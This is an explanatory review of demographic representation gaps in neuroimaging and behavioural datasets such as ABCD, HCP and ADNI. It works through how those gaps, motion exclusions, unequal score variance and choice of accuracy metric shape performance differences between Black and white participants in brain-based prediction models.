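# Representation gaps in human-participant data and the fairness of models trained on them

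## Who takes part in studies of brain and behaviour, and how a gap reaches a model

A representation gap is a difference between a group's share of a dataset and its share of the population that a model should serve. Such gaps are common in research on the brain and behaviour. Researchers use data from study participants to train models that predict memory scores from brain scans, detect dementia early or forecast people's choices. Most of those participants have been white, Western and educated, so the models may work less well for everyone else. Researchers check for this by measuring the performance gap, which is the difference in a model's error or accuracy between two groups of people whose data were not used in training.

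A representation gap does not always produce a performance gap. A model can predict as accurately for a group that is scarce in its training data as for other groups, or less accurately for a group that has its full share. Its accuracy for each group depends on how the groups differ and on what the model can learn about the difference.

### What the datasets contain

A behavioural dataset records people's scores on memory and reasoning tests, their answers to questionnaires, and their choices in experiments. A neuroimaging dataset adds measurements of the brain. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio waves to make pictures of the brain's structure. Functional MRI (fMRI) takes pictures every second or so to track changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical signals through electrodes on the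 scalp.

Researchers often use an fMRI scan to compute functional connectivity, which is how strongly the activity of pairs of brain regions rises and falls together. With 352 regions there are 61,776 pairs, so each person's scan yields 61,776 numbers. A model then learns to predict a phenotype (a measured trait such as a memory score) from those numbers. Foundation models are trained in two stages. Developers first hide short stretches of many unlabelled recordings and train the model to fill them in, then adapt it to particular tasks with far fewer labelled examples (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026, *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*).

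Studies in this field often use one of two US datasets. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study (ABCD) enrolled 9- and 10-year-olds at 21 sites between 2016 and 2018, with recruitment targets based on school and census data, according to *Measurement Equivalence Across Sex, Race/Ethnicity, and Intersectional Identity*. *Strengthening through adversity* reports that its 11,878 children were 52.0% white, 15.0% Black, 20.3% Latino, 2.1% Asian or Pacific Islander and 10.5% other. The Human Connectome Project (HCP), an older and smaller study, scanned and tested about 1,200 adults aged 22 to 35 over two days each at Washington University in St. Louis, according to *Ethnoracial disparities in cognition are associated with multiple socioeconomic status-stress pathways*. Of the 1,053 HCP participants in *The structural brain network topology of episodic memory*, 75.9% were white, 14.1% Black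 and 6.0% Asian or Pacific Islander, and 8.4% were Hispanic, a category that overlaps with the others.

Because Hispanic people can also be white, the gap is easy to misjudge. In *Increasing the representation of minoritized youth for inclusive and reproducible brain-behavior associations*, Ramduny, Uddin and colleagues (2024) cite HCP's white share of about 76% as a sign of poor inclusion, just after giving the US population as 59.3% white. But HCP's figure includes white Hispanic people, and the 59.3% excludes them. With them included, the national share in 2021 was 75.7%. HCP's shortfall is in Hispanic participants, since Hispanic people make up 18.9% of the US population. Its Black share is close to the national one, but amounts to only 148 people.

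### Who is in the data

*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) introduced the acronym WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. It cites a count of participants in leading journals from six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007, which found that 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 67% of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

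Henrich and colleagues noted that a narrow sample would be tolerable if people everywhere responded alike, or if the people studied were near the middle of the human range. Their review found that neither was true. Even a visual illusion in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal varied in strength across 16 societies, and WEIRD participants were frequently at the extreme across many tasks. The review does not show that human psychology differs everywhere. The three psychologists expected a full study to find a great many similarities, but they complained that nobody could yet say which findings were universal.

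In *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026) coded 1,293 samples from five British psychology journals published between 2021 and 2023. Western countries supplied 67.6% of the samples, Asia 9.9% and Africa 1.2%. Another 13.1% had no reported country, and if most of those were Western, the Western share could reach about 80%. These figures don't establish a fall from the earlier 96%, because the journals differ and a study covering three countries counted as three samples. Only 18.9% of the samples consisted solely of students, but 36.6% came from online crowdsourcing platforms, whose users tend to be younger, whiter and more educated than the general population. Race was not reported for almost two thirds of the samples, so no racial gap can be calculated for them.

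Brain imaging research on Alzheimer's disease is the best-documented case outside psychology, and the groups it underrepresents are at higher risk of the disease. Black Americans are about twice as likely as white Americans to develop it, and Hispanic Americans one and a half times as likely. *Quantification of race/ethnicity representation in Alzheimer's disease neuroimaging research in the USA* (Lim, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) reviews 719 US studies that reported the race or ethnicity of their participants. In the median study, 88.9% of participants were white. The review also covers 44 databases that supplied another 1,745 studies.

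| Group | Share of US population aged 65 and over | Median study | Mean study | Median database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | 76% | 87.4% | 71.4% | 83.7% |
| Black | 9% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 11.6% |
| Hispanic | 9% | 3.4% | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| Asian American | 5% | 0% | 2.9% | 1.8% |

The mean and the median tell different stories because a small number of studies set out to recruit minority participants. Black and Hispanic volunteers exist in this literature, but they are concentrated in a few places, and a researcher who picks up a typical dataset will find few of them. The median database looks better than it should for a similar reason. It treats all 44 databases alike, when 1,219 of the 1,745 studies used a single one, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), whose first phase was 90.4% non-Hispanic white. Change over time has been slight. The median white share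 went from 89.5% in studies published up to 2017 to 88.5% afterwards, and the median Black share rose from 5.6% to 8.3%. (The review's abstract gives 3.4% for the earlier period, which does not match its own detailed results.)

Counting patients instead of studies gives much the same result. Heng and Rittman (2023), in *Understanding ethnic diversity in open dementia neuroimaging data sets*, counted 20,547 white, 1,958 Afro-Caribbean and 1,211 Asian dementia patients in open datasets worldwide. One American collection, run by the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center, held about four fifths of the total. The next largest, UK Biobank, was 95.5% white, compared with 81.7% of the population in the census for England and Wales.

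More than half of those Asian patients come from four datasets in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Pooling these with the American data raises the number of Asian patients, but it also makes ethnicity correlate with hospital, scanner and protocol. A model trained on the pooled data could therefore treat differences between scanners as differences between people. Hanley and colleagues argue that combining datasets for foundation models may only add one skewed sample to another, and that whether it improves representation needs checking each time.

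The most recent counts show the same general pattern. Singhal, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 24 public datasets in *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer’s disease datasets*. Sixteen came mainly from the United States, nine were more than 80% white, and twelve did not report ethnicity. They found the datasets by asking five chatbots, which are more likely to name well-known collections, so the list is incomplete and misses several datasets with more diverse participants.

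Hospital archives are a newer and larger source. The model in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) was trained on scans from 282,693 patients in the New York area. Its developers could match about 155,000 of these patients to demographic records. Roughly 52% of those matched were white, 9% were Black and 4% were Asian or Pacific Islander, while a third were recorded as other, unknown or refused. Because that last group is so large, the size of the representation gap is unknown.

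### How a gap gets into a model

A gap reaches a model most simply when researchers never recruit some people, so the model has no data about them. Ethnicity is only part of this. Lim and colleagues note that volunteers in large databases are also better educated, better off and less likely to live in deprived areas than the general population. A dataset that matches the population's ethnic proportions can therefore still overrepresent the wealthier members of each group.

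Researchers also exclude some people after collecting their data. Head movement corrupts fMRI and inflates estimates of connectivity, so most analyses drop anyone who moved too much. Ramduny and colleagues applied a common cutoff, average movement below 0.2 millimetres from one image to the next, to 5,733 ABCD children. This kept 2,266 of 3,676 white children (62%), 666 of 1,247 Hispanic children (53%) and 410 of 810 Black children (51%). The Black share of the sample fell from 14.1% to 12.3%, although the dataset had been carefully designed to match the country. *Brain-wide functional connectivity patterns support general cognitive ability* used a combination of quality and completeness rules that reduced the ABCD sample from 11,875 children to 5,937. The white share was 58.6% after these exclusions, compared with 52.0% at enrolment. In *Balancing Data Quality and Bias*, Peverill, Russell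 and colleagues (2025) report that scan quality is related to a broad set of participant characteristics, so a stricter rule gives cleaner data but risks a more biased sample. EEG studies also lose participants when electrodes fit poorly over some kinds of hair.

Instead of excluding children who moved too much, Ramduny and colleagues also tried using only each child's 100 stillest moments, which kept all but one of the 5,733 children. The results for white children changed little. Among Black children, the average correlation between the strongest brain connection and cognitive score was 0.13 in the low-movement group and 0.07 when the other children were included. The children who moved more may differ from the rest, or their scans may have stayed noisier. With samples of 410 and 810 children, the difference could also be due to chance. Still, the drop is a reason not to assume that children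 who lie still represent those who move.

The remaining routes can hurt a group even when its members are in the data. They involve faults in the scores and distribution shift, which is a difference between groups in the inputs, the outcomes, or how inputs relate to outcomes.

A model's inputs can differ between groups. Heng and Rittman cite a meta-analysis of patients with mild cognitive impairment in which levels of tau, a protein that marks Alzheimer's disease, were about half a standard deviation lower in the spinal fluid of African Americans than of white patients. If the disease is equally advanced in both groups, a cutoff set on white patients will miss more of the African Americans. Brain volumes may present the same problem. *Multi-Racial Normative Data for Lobar and Subcortical Brain Volumes in Old Age* concluded that reference ranges for Korean and white adults may be incompatible.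 A difference in inputs does not always cause harm. If the same rule links inputs to outcomes for everyone and the model has learned that rule, it will also work for people with unusual inputs. It can fail them if it has learned the rule only over the range of inputs found in the majority.

The problem is harder when the same input means different things in different groups. *Generalizability of developmental EEG* cites a study of children in Bangladesh, where the link between family socioeconomic status and EEG power (the strength of the brain's electrical signal) was the opposite of the one usually found in WEIRD samples. A model trained on data from WEIRD children would get the direction of this link wrong in Bangladesh, however much of that data it was trained on.

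In practice these differences are hard to tell from real differences in health. Singhal and colleagues describe work by Moguilner and colleagues on brain clocks, models that estimate a person's age from a scan. Across more than 5,300 people in 15 countries, the difference between estimated and actual age was larger in Latin American cohorts than in European ones. Singhal and colleagues take this as evidence that regional disparities affect how well such measures perform. The larger difference could equally mean that the models are working, because brain clocks are meant to identify people whose brains have aged faster than normal, and some populations may have had harder lives. Only an independent measure of brain health could show which explanation is right.

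The last way a gap reaches a model is through the scores the model learns to predict. Singhal and colleagues point out that standard dementia tests were developed mainly with Western, English-speaking, educated people, and someone with little schooling may lose points for reasons unrelated to memory. They also cite an example from outside brain imaging, Obermeyer and colleagues' study of an algorithm that used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill the Black patients were. This kind of fault is the easiest to miss because researchers usually test a model against the same type of score they trained it on, and a model that reproduces a biased score will look accurate for everyone. Researchers therefore have to check the scores before they build a model, by testing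 whether people with the same underlying trait get the same score whatever their group. *Measurement Equivalence Across Sex, Race/Ethnicity, and Intersectional Identity* reports such a test for an ABCD questionnaire on perceived discrimination.

### A worked example with two slopes

A small calculation shows when a group's share matters. Suppose a score depends on a single brain measure, $x$, standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and that both groups have the same average score. In the majority group, which is 90% of the data, the true slope is 1.0, so one more unit of $x$ goes with one more unit of score. In the minority group the true slope is 0.4. A researcher who ignores the groups fits one line to everybody by least squares. Because $x$ has the same spread in both groups, the fitted slope is the average of the true slopes, weighted by share:

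$$b = 0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.94$$

For a group with true slope $\beta$, the line misses by $(\beta - b)x$. Since $x$ has variance 1, the average squared miss is $(\beta - b)^2$. This is excess error, on top of the noise that no model could predict. It is $0.06^2 = 0.0036$ for the majority and $0.54^2 = 0.2916$ for the minority, or 81 times as much.

| Training data | Fitted slope | Excess error, majority | Excess error, minority | Average over a 90/10 population |
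|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.3600 | 0.0360 |
| 90% majority, 10% minority | 0.94 | 0.0036 | 0.2916 | 0.0324 |
| Half and half | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |

Going from no minority participants to a proportionate 10% removes less than a fifth of the minority's excess error. So a model can work badly for the minority even when its training data has no representation gap. Balancing the data closes the performance gap, but the majority's excess error rises 25-fold and the population average nearly triples. The balanced line is also wrong for everyone, since nobody's true slope is 0.7. The underlying problem is using one line for both groups. A model with a separate slope for each group would have no excess error except what comes from estimating the slopes from a limited number of people.

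In that exception, where the model fits a separate slope for each group, the absolute number of minority participants limits how well the model can learn about them. Suppose the minority is 10% of 1,000 people in one study and 10% of 100,000 in another. A single line fitted to everyone depends on the minority's share, so its slope is about 0.94 in both studies and the extra 99,000 people do almost nothing for the minority. With separate slopes, the larger study gives a much more precise estimate of the minority's slope. If the unpredictable part of the score has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of that slope is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of minority participants. This is 0.1 with 100 minority participants and 0.01 with 10,000.

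Heng and Rittman calculated the smallest difference a dementia study could reliably detect between two groups of a given size, with 90% power at the usual 5% significance level. The limit is 0.03 standard deviations with 20,547 people in each group, 0.10 with 1,958, and 0.13 with 1,211. The calculation uses the number of people in each group, not their share of the total. By this standard, the open data already hold enough Afro-Caribbean patients to find moderate effects, even though they are only about 8% of the total, but the limit for the 134 patients in the "other" category is 0.40.

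Whether the minority's share of the training data matters depends on the assumptions. If both groups have a slope of 1.0, the fitted line has a slope of about 1.0 under any mixture, so a majority-only dataset does no harm. If the slopes are equal but the minority's scores are noisier, say with an unpredictable variance of 1.0 compared with 0.5 for the majority, the minority's squared error is twice the majority's, even if everyone in the training data comes from the minority. A better test might reduce that gap, but more recruitment cannot.

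### Measuring the difference between groups

The choice of measure affects whether a study reports a performance gap and how large the reported gap is. Three measures are common when the model predicts a number.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and true scores, in the units of the test. Correlation describes how well the predictions put people in order and follow a straight-line relation with the truth. Predictive COD, the coefficient of determination on new people, is one minus the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the true scores:

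$$\text{COD} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of true scores}}$$

A COD of 1 means perfect prediction. At 0 the model does no better than giving everyone the group's average score, and below 0 it does worse.

The two-slope example shows how far COD and correlation can diverge. Suppose the unpredictable variance is 0.5 in both groups. Under the 90/10 mixture, COD is 0.66 for the majority but −0.20 for the minority, which means the model predicts minority outcomes less accurately than their mean would. Balancing the data raises the minority's COD to 0.11, but their correlation is 0.49 in both cases. Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, so it reflects neither the error in the slope nor the partial correction from balancing. Researchers who reported only correlations would conclude that the composition of the training data made no difference.

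COD also has a weakness, which is that it depends on how spread out a group's scores are. If a model is off by exactly 10 points for every person in two groups, its mean absolute error is 10 in both. But its COD is 0.56 in a group where the standard deviation of true scores is 15, and 0 in a group where it is 10. The model's mistakes are the same size in both groups, but only in the first does it do better than simply predicting the group's average score.

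Models that sort people into categories need other measures, because plain accuracy misleads when one category is rare. If 10% of people are ill, a model that labels everyone healthy is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ill people the model identifies and the share of healthy people it clears, so the same model scores 50%. Equal opportunity is a fairness criterion that holds when the model finds the same share of people who have the condition in every group. A model can have equal balanced accuracy across groups and still fail this criterion. Suppose it finds 90% of the ill and clears 60% of the healthy in one group, but finds 60% of the ill and clears 90% of the healthy in another. Balanced accuracy is 75% in both, yet the model misses 10% of ill people in the first group and 40% in the second.

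None of these measures makes up for having too few people to test on. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (2026), a study of how well models can infer race and other traits from scans, used ADNI data with only 84 Black participants, 5.2% of the total. Balanced accuracy stops the majority from dominating the result, but the minority's accuracy, which is half of the average, is still estimated from those few people. If a model is right for 80% of 84 people, the 95% margin of error is almost nine percentage points either way, compared with two points for 1,500 people.

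## Predicting test scores from resting brain scans in Black and white Americans

By 2022 many researchers were predicting test scores from functional connectivity, but hardly anyone had compared the accuracy of those predictions between racial groups. Li, Bzdok and colleagues (2022) compared it for Black and white Americans in *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*. They used resting-state scans, taken while people lie in the scanner without doing a task, from both the HCP and ABCD datasets. Models trained on everyone in a dataset made larger errors for Black participants on most measures. Training on Black participants alone reduced the gap but did not remove it, so the shortage of Black participants can be only part of the cause.

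### How the comparison worked

After excluding scans with too much movement and people with missing data, Li and colleagues had 948 adults from HCP (721 white, 129 Black) and 5,351 children from ABCD (2,999 white, 635 Black). They divided each brain into 419 regions, so every person's scan gave 87,571 connection strengths. They then trained a separate model for each behavioural measure, using kernel ridge regression. This method predicts a new person's score from the scores of people with similar connectivity:

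$$\hat{y} = k^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}y$$

Here $y$ lists the scores of the training participants, $K$ holds the similarity between each pair of them, $k$ holds the new person's similarity to each of them, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Similarity is the correlation between two people's connection strengths. The number $\lambda$ keeps the model from fitting noise. When $\lambda$ is large, the prediction is close to a sum of the training participants' scores weighted by similarity. Race is not an input, but in HCP about three quarters of the scores in that sum belong to white participants.

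Before fitting the models, the team used linear regression to remove variation associated with age, gender, head motion, head size and education from both the scans and the scores. For HCP, they also did this for household income. For ABCD, they used the parents' education and left out income because 93 of the 635 Black children had no usable income figure.

A simple comparison of errors could still reflect differences in age, movement or the range of scores, so the team measured the performance gap only in matched pairs of one Black and one white participant. They chose the pairs with the Hungarian algorithm, which minimizes the total difference between paired participants. In HCP they matched on age, gender, head motion and the score itself. In ABCD they also matched on head size and parental education, and paired children only within the same study site.

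The comparison left out participants without a match, but they stayed in the training data. In HCP, 28 of the 129 Black participants had no match, and those 28 were more often female, less educated and poorer than the Black sample as a whole. In ABCD, the team found between 192 and 301 pairs, depending on the measure, so the comparison excluded more than half of the Black children.

To test each model on new people, the team split the HCP participants into ten parts, keeping families together, then trained on nine parts and tested on the tenth. They repeated this with 40 different splits. For ABCD, they grouped the 19 sites into ten sets, then trained on seven sets and tested on the other three, in all 120 possible combinations, so the test children always came from sites that were not used in training.

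The main measure was the predictive coefficient of determination (COD). Li and colleagues divided each group's mean squared error by the variance of scores among the Black and white participants in the training data, rather than by the group's own variance as in the usual formula. A lower COD for one group therefore means only that its mean squared error was larger.

### Larger errors for Black participants

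HCP had 58 behavioural measures, and matching worked for 51 of them. The models predicted six of these better than chance and with a correlation above 0.15 between predicted and true scores. Five of the six had a higher COD for white participants: spatial orientation, grip strength, reading aloud, cognitive flexibility and the personality trait openness. Across all 51 measures, predictions were more accurate for white participants on 42 and for Black participants on none.

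The ABCD results were less one-sided. The models could predict nine or ten of the 36 measures (the paper gives both numbers). Predictions were more accurate for white children on four of these: picture vocabulary, working memory, card sorting, and crystallised cognition (a summary of acquired knowledge). They were more accurate for Black children on matrix reasoning, a test with visual puzzles. Across all 36 measures, accuracy differed between the groups on 25, and was higher for white children on 20 of those.

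The totals of 42 and 20 look like the strongest evidence, but most of the measures in them are ones that the models could barely predict. Suppose a model has learned nothing and gives everyone the same prediction $c$. Its mean squared error for a group with average score $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is then

$$\text{MSE} = \sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2$$

The groups can differ in both terms, so such a model can have a performance gap without having learned anything about the brain. Matching on scores reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The results for five of the six predictable measures in HCP, and for the four in ABCD, are better evidence about prediction from brain scans.

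The overall pattern also held with linear ridge regression, which gives each connection its own weight and penalises large weights. Its predictions favoured white participants for all seven predictable HCP measures and three of the six predictable ABCD measures. The pattern also held without removing the influence of age, education and the other background variables, although in ABCD the predictions then favoured white children for six of the 15 predictable measures and Black children for three.

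### Changing who is in the training data

To find out how much the makeup of the training data mattered, Li and colleagues retrained the ABCD models on three smaller samples. One contained only the Black children from the training sites, about 400 according to The Transmitter's *Biases skew behavioral predictions from brain scans*. Another contained an equal number of white children chosen at random from the same sites. The third combined the two. HCP had too few Black participants for this experiment.

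| Training data (ABCD, 36 measures) | More accurate for white children | More accurate for Black children | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White children only | 25 | 1 | 10 |
| Equal numbers | 22 | 5 | 9 |
| Black children only | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Full dataset | 20 | 5 | 11 |
| Full dataset, linear ridge regression | 23 | 1 | 12 |
| Full dataset, background variables left in | 20 | 7 | 9 |

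The makeup of the training data explains only part of the models' advantage for white children. Models trained only on white children favoured white children on 24 more measures than they favoured Black children. Models trained only on Black children still favoured white children, by 10 measures, whereas they would have favoured Black children by about 24 if the training data were the whole explanation. Models trained on equal numbers of Black and white children favoured white children by 17. On this rough count, training on only one group moves the balance by about seven measures in either direction from that 17.

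This count is very rough because it treats tiny and large differences alike, and because the measures overlap, with the summary scores for cognition built from other tests on the list. Some results were also unstable. Predictions of matrix reasoning favoured Black children when the model was trained on the full dataset, but white children when it was trained on either group alone.

The table also gives little support for balancing a dataset by discarding white participants. Models trained on the full, mostly white dataset favoured white children by 15 measures, slightly less than the 17 for models trained on equal numbers of Black and white children. The full training sets were several times larger, which may have made up for their imbalance.

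Accuracy for Black children alone gives better evidence that representation matters. For several measures, including picture vocabulary, working memory, overall cognition and delayed recall of a word list, models trained only on Black children predicted Black children's scores more accurately than models trained on either of the other samples. The equal-numbers sample contained the same Black children plus as many white children, so adding white children to the training data made these predictions worse. Extra data should not reduce accuracy if connectivity relates to scores in the same way in both groups, but we would expect it to if the relation differs, as in the two-slope example.

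A difference in slopes between the groups cannot explain why a gap remained after training only on Black participants, because a model fitted to one group can learn that group's slope. Other possible explanations are that the scans or scores of Black children are noisier, that connectivity is more weakly linked to their scores, or that the scan processing suits white children better.

### Which way the errors ran

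The models tested in ABCD underpredicted Black children's scores for overall cognition, working memory, delayed recall and attention control, relative to their predictions for white children. They also overpredicted Black children's social problems, aggression, rule-breaking and physical complaints by the same comparison. A clinic that used such a model to help diagnose behavioural disorders would wrongly flag more Black children.

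Li and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on white participants may learn an average score closer to the white average, but this cannot fully explain these errors. The two children in a matched pair have nearly the same true score, so a wrong average would affect both predictions alike. For the model to predict a lower score for the Black child, the two scans must differ in a way that the model associates with lower scores.

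The model may use connectivity as a stand-in for race. Suppose that, because of unequal schooling, white children in the training data average 100 on a test and Black children average 90, and that the scans show which group a child belongs to but nothing else that helps predict scores. The model will predict about 100 for every white child and 90 for every Black child. For a matched pair who both scored 95, its prediction will be about five points too high for the white child and five too low for the Black child. The same process would overpredict behaviour problems in any group that had more of them on average.

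Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, but later work shows that scans contain the information it requires. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, trained models to tell Black from white HCP participants by their connectivity. After adjusting for education, income, head size and motion, the models classified 77.9% of people correctly with a standard map of brain regions and 85.3% with a separate map for each person. In a sample of HCP participants aged 6 to 21, the accuracies were 62.5% and 81.7%.

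In HCP, the direction of the errors was less consistent. The models overpredicted Black adults' arithmetic and visual memory scores and underpredicted their grip strength. They also overpredicted social support and underpredicted feelings of rejection, which could lead someone relying on the models to overlook distress. Li and colleagues treated these results with caution because the white adults chosen as matches changed from one split to the next.

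To see what the models had learned, they also calculated how the strength of each connection varied with the predicted scores and with the true scores of Black and of white test participants. The models tended to be more accurate for the group whose true pattern resembled the learned one. This relationship was weak, and some of it follows from the method. The predictions come from these same connections, so a model can hardly predict a group's scores well while getting most of that group's associations wrong.

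Models trained only on Black children linked stronger connectivity between a visual network and a limbic network (one involved in emotion) to lower delayed recall scores, while models trained only on white children linked it to higher scores. Other patterns were similar in both. Each sample had only about 400 children, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Comparing models trained on two random samples of white children would show how much difference to expect from chance alone.

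### When the measures of accuracy disagree

Li and colleagues repeated the analyses with correlation in place of COD. The retraining results held up, and accuracy was still higher for white participants on most of the predictable measures. But on 13 measures in HCP and five in ABCD, the two accuracy metrics led to different conclusions, typically because COD was higher for white participants and correlation was higher for Black participants.

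Part of the reason is that a group's mean squared error has two components:

$$\text{MSE} = (\text{average error})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

If a model predicts every Black participant's score five points too low, COD falls but correlation does not change. This kind of shift was larger for Black participants than for white participants on six of the 13 HCP measures and three of the five ABCD measures. On those three ABCD measures (two concerning symptoms of psychosis and mania, and one concerning drive), the models overpredicted Black children's scores.

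The other reason is that the two groups' scores can differ in variance, as they did significantly for 13 HCP measures even after matching. These models tend to predict scores closer to the middle than the true ones, so their largest errors are for people with extreme scores. A group with more such people will have a larger squared error even if the model has learned the right relation between brain scans and scores for that group.

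Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) focused mainly on this difference in variance, called heteroscedasticity, in *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models*. They applied Levene's test, which compares how far people typically lie from their own group's average, to scans from 3,892 white and 844 Black children in ABCD. Of 35,778 resting-state connections, 16% differed in variance at the usual 5% significance level, compared with about 5% expected by chance. They then tried several corrections.

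| Correction | Resting-state connections with unequal variance | Of these, share with greater variance in Black children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 62% |
| Age, sex, family income and head motion | 14.7% | 69% |
| Study site | 10.7% | 58% |
| Equal numbers of Black and white children | 12.0% | 62% |
| Allowance for the number of tests | 2.4% | 70% |
| All of these | 0.006% (two connections) | 100% |

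No single adjustment for background, site or sample size removed the excess, but almost no differences remained significant when all the adjustments were combined with a correction for multiple tests. There is therefore little firm evidence of unequal variance for any particular connection. This does not show that the variances are equal, because balancing the groups left only 844 white children and gave the combined analysis much less power to find small differences. Fields and colleagues reply that models add up thousands of small effects, so differences too small to detect individually could still matter in total.

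In scans made while the children played a game for money, variability differed between Black and white children in 23% of connections before correction, a larger share than in resting scans. Of those connections, 92% varied more among Black children, but only ten still differed after all the corrections. In scans made during a memory task and a task that required stopping a response, 12% and 16% of connections differed, no more than in resting scans. For white matter, which contains the brain's long-distance fibres, 79% of the unequal measures varied more among white children before correction. After correction for site alone, 99% varied more among Black children, so differences between sites had produced the original pattern.

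Unequal variance was much clearer in the behavioural scores. Fields and colleagues used the same 36 measures as Li and colleagues, with a larger sample that did not require scans. After allowing for the number of tests, they found unequal variance in 30 measures, 27 of which varied more among Black children. For overall cognition, the standard deviation was 9.23 among Black children and 8.22 among white children, a difference of about 26% in variance. For parents' reports of rule-breaking, the standard deviations were 2.34 and 1.65, so the variance was about twice as large among Black children. Most children score near zero on such scales, so a group with a higher average will usually have a larger spread too. Some of the difference in variance may therefore reflect a difference in averages.

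The team then trained models to predict the 36 scores from resting-state connectivity. Their main method picks the 10% of connections most strongly related to a score, adds them up for each person and fits a line. It predicted 20 of the scores at least modestly well. Which group the models favoured depended on the measure of accuracy. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was higher for Black children on 15 of the 20, but their mean squared error was also higher on 18.

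A simulation in the paper shows how this can happen without any difference in how connectivity relates to scores. Two groups have the same slope of 0.5 between a predictor $X$ and an outcome $Y$, so one line is right for both. Only the variances differ. With slope $\beta$, the expected correlation and error in a group are

$$r = \frac{\beta\,\sigma_X}{\sigma_Y}, \qquad \text{MSE} = \sigma_Y^2 - \beta^2\sigma_X^2$$

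These formulas give the following results for the paper's settings. The last column uses a shared denominator, as Li and colleagues did, and sets it to group 1's variance of 3.

| Group | Variance of $X$ | Variance of $Y$ | Correlation | MSE | COD, own variance | COD, shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.29 | 2.75 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Group 2, $Y$ more variable | 1 | 6 | 0.20 | 5.75 | 0.04 | −0.92 |
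| Group 2, $X$ more variable | 2 | 3 | 0.41 | 2.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Group 2, both doubled | 2 | 6 | 0.29 | 5.50 | 0.08 | −0.83 |
| Group 2, $X$ doubled, $Y$ up by half | 2 | 4.5 | 0.33 | 4.00 | 0.11 | −0.33 |

The last row reproduces the conflict in the ABCD models, with a higher correlation and a higher error in the same group. Recruiting more participants would not help in that case, because the line is already correct. The larger errors still matter to the people in that group, because a less accurate prediction is less useful to them whatever the reason.

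This is a doubtful explanation for the gap that Li and colleagues found, at least in ABCD. They had matched the children on their scores, and no ABCD measure then differed significantly in variance between the groups. But with 250 children in each group, the ratio of the two standard deviations has a standard error of about 6%, so a significance test would often miss a 12% difference like the one for overall cognition. The explanation is more plausible in HCP, where 13 measures still had unequal variance after matching.

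The evidence that unequal variance affects the predictions themselves is also modest. Predicted scores were more spread out for Black children on 16 of the 20 measures, but only two of those differences remained significant after correcting for multiple tests, and only one did when the numbers of Black and white children were equal. Adding adjustments for site, age, sex, head motion and income left two differences significant at the 5% level before correcting for multiple tests. The direction was similar with three other algorithms, and Fields and colleagues describe the pattern as robust. But the 20 measures are related to one another, so 16 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

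### What race stands for in the data

The racial categories in these studies are self-reported. They correlate with income, schooling, neighbourhood and how other people treat a person, and a model can pick up any of these that are reflected in the scans. Li and colleagues therefore warn against reading their results as evidence of biological differences between Black and white Americans. Their study could measure a gap in accuracy but could not separate genetic from environmental causes.

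Han and colleagues tried to identify some of the social factors involved. In HCP, the connections that helped predict race overlapped heavily with those that helped predict income and education. The patterns correlated at −0.70 for income and −0.61 for education, with negative values because Black participants had lower average income and education. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an association between two variables is explained by a third. Education and substance use accounted for part of the association between race and functional organisation, but the result for income did not hold in every check. All the data come from one point in time, so the analysis cannot show that schooling changed participants' brains.

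The same team compared their brain maps with maps of gene activity and found similar patterns. This similarity does little to explain why groups differ, because the gene maps come from six donors and show where in the brain a gene is active, not whether its activity differs between Black and white people. Only 465 of 1,701 genes that other researchers had linked to ancestry appeared in the team's list. Han and colleagues take this as a hint that environment and lifestyle matter more than ancestry for the differences they found.

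Exposure to racism is another possible explanation. Fields and colleagues argue that discrimination, stress and unequal access to support affect some Black children far more than others, which would make the group more varied. They chose the word "racialized" to refer to this social process. The hypothesis is reasonable, but their analysis did not include measures of discrimination or stress, so they could not test whether children with more exposure are further from the average.

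Some of the gap may come from the scans. Fields and colleagues had scores for 6,913 white and 2,094 Black children, but usable scans and complete data for only 56% of the white children and 40% of the Black children. Even scans that pass the usual checks can give biased measurements. *Addressing artifactual bias in large, automated MRI analyses of brain development* (2025) reports that visual inspection of 11,263 structural scans from ABCD found 55.1% to be of suboptimal quality, and that these scans gave biased measurements of the thickness and area of the brain's outer layer. These scans were structural, but functional scans are at least as sensitive to movement. Regressing out average head motion, as Li and colleagues did, removes only the part of this noise that increases linearly with movement.

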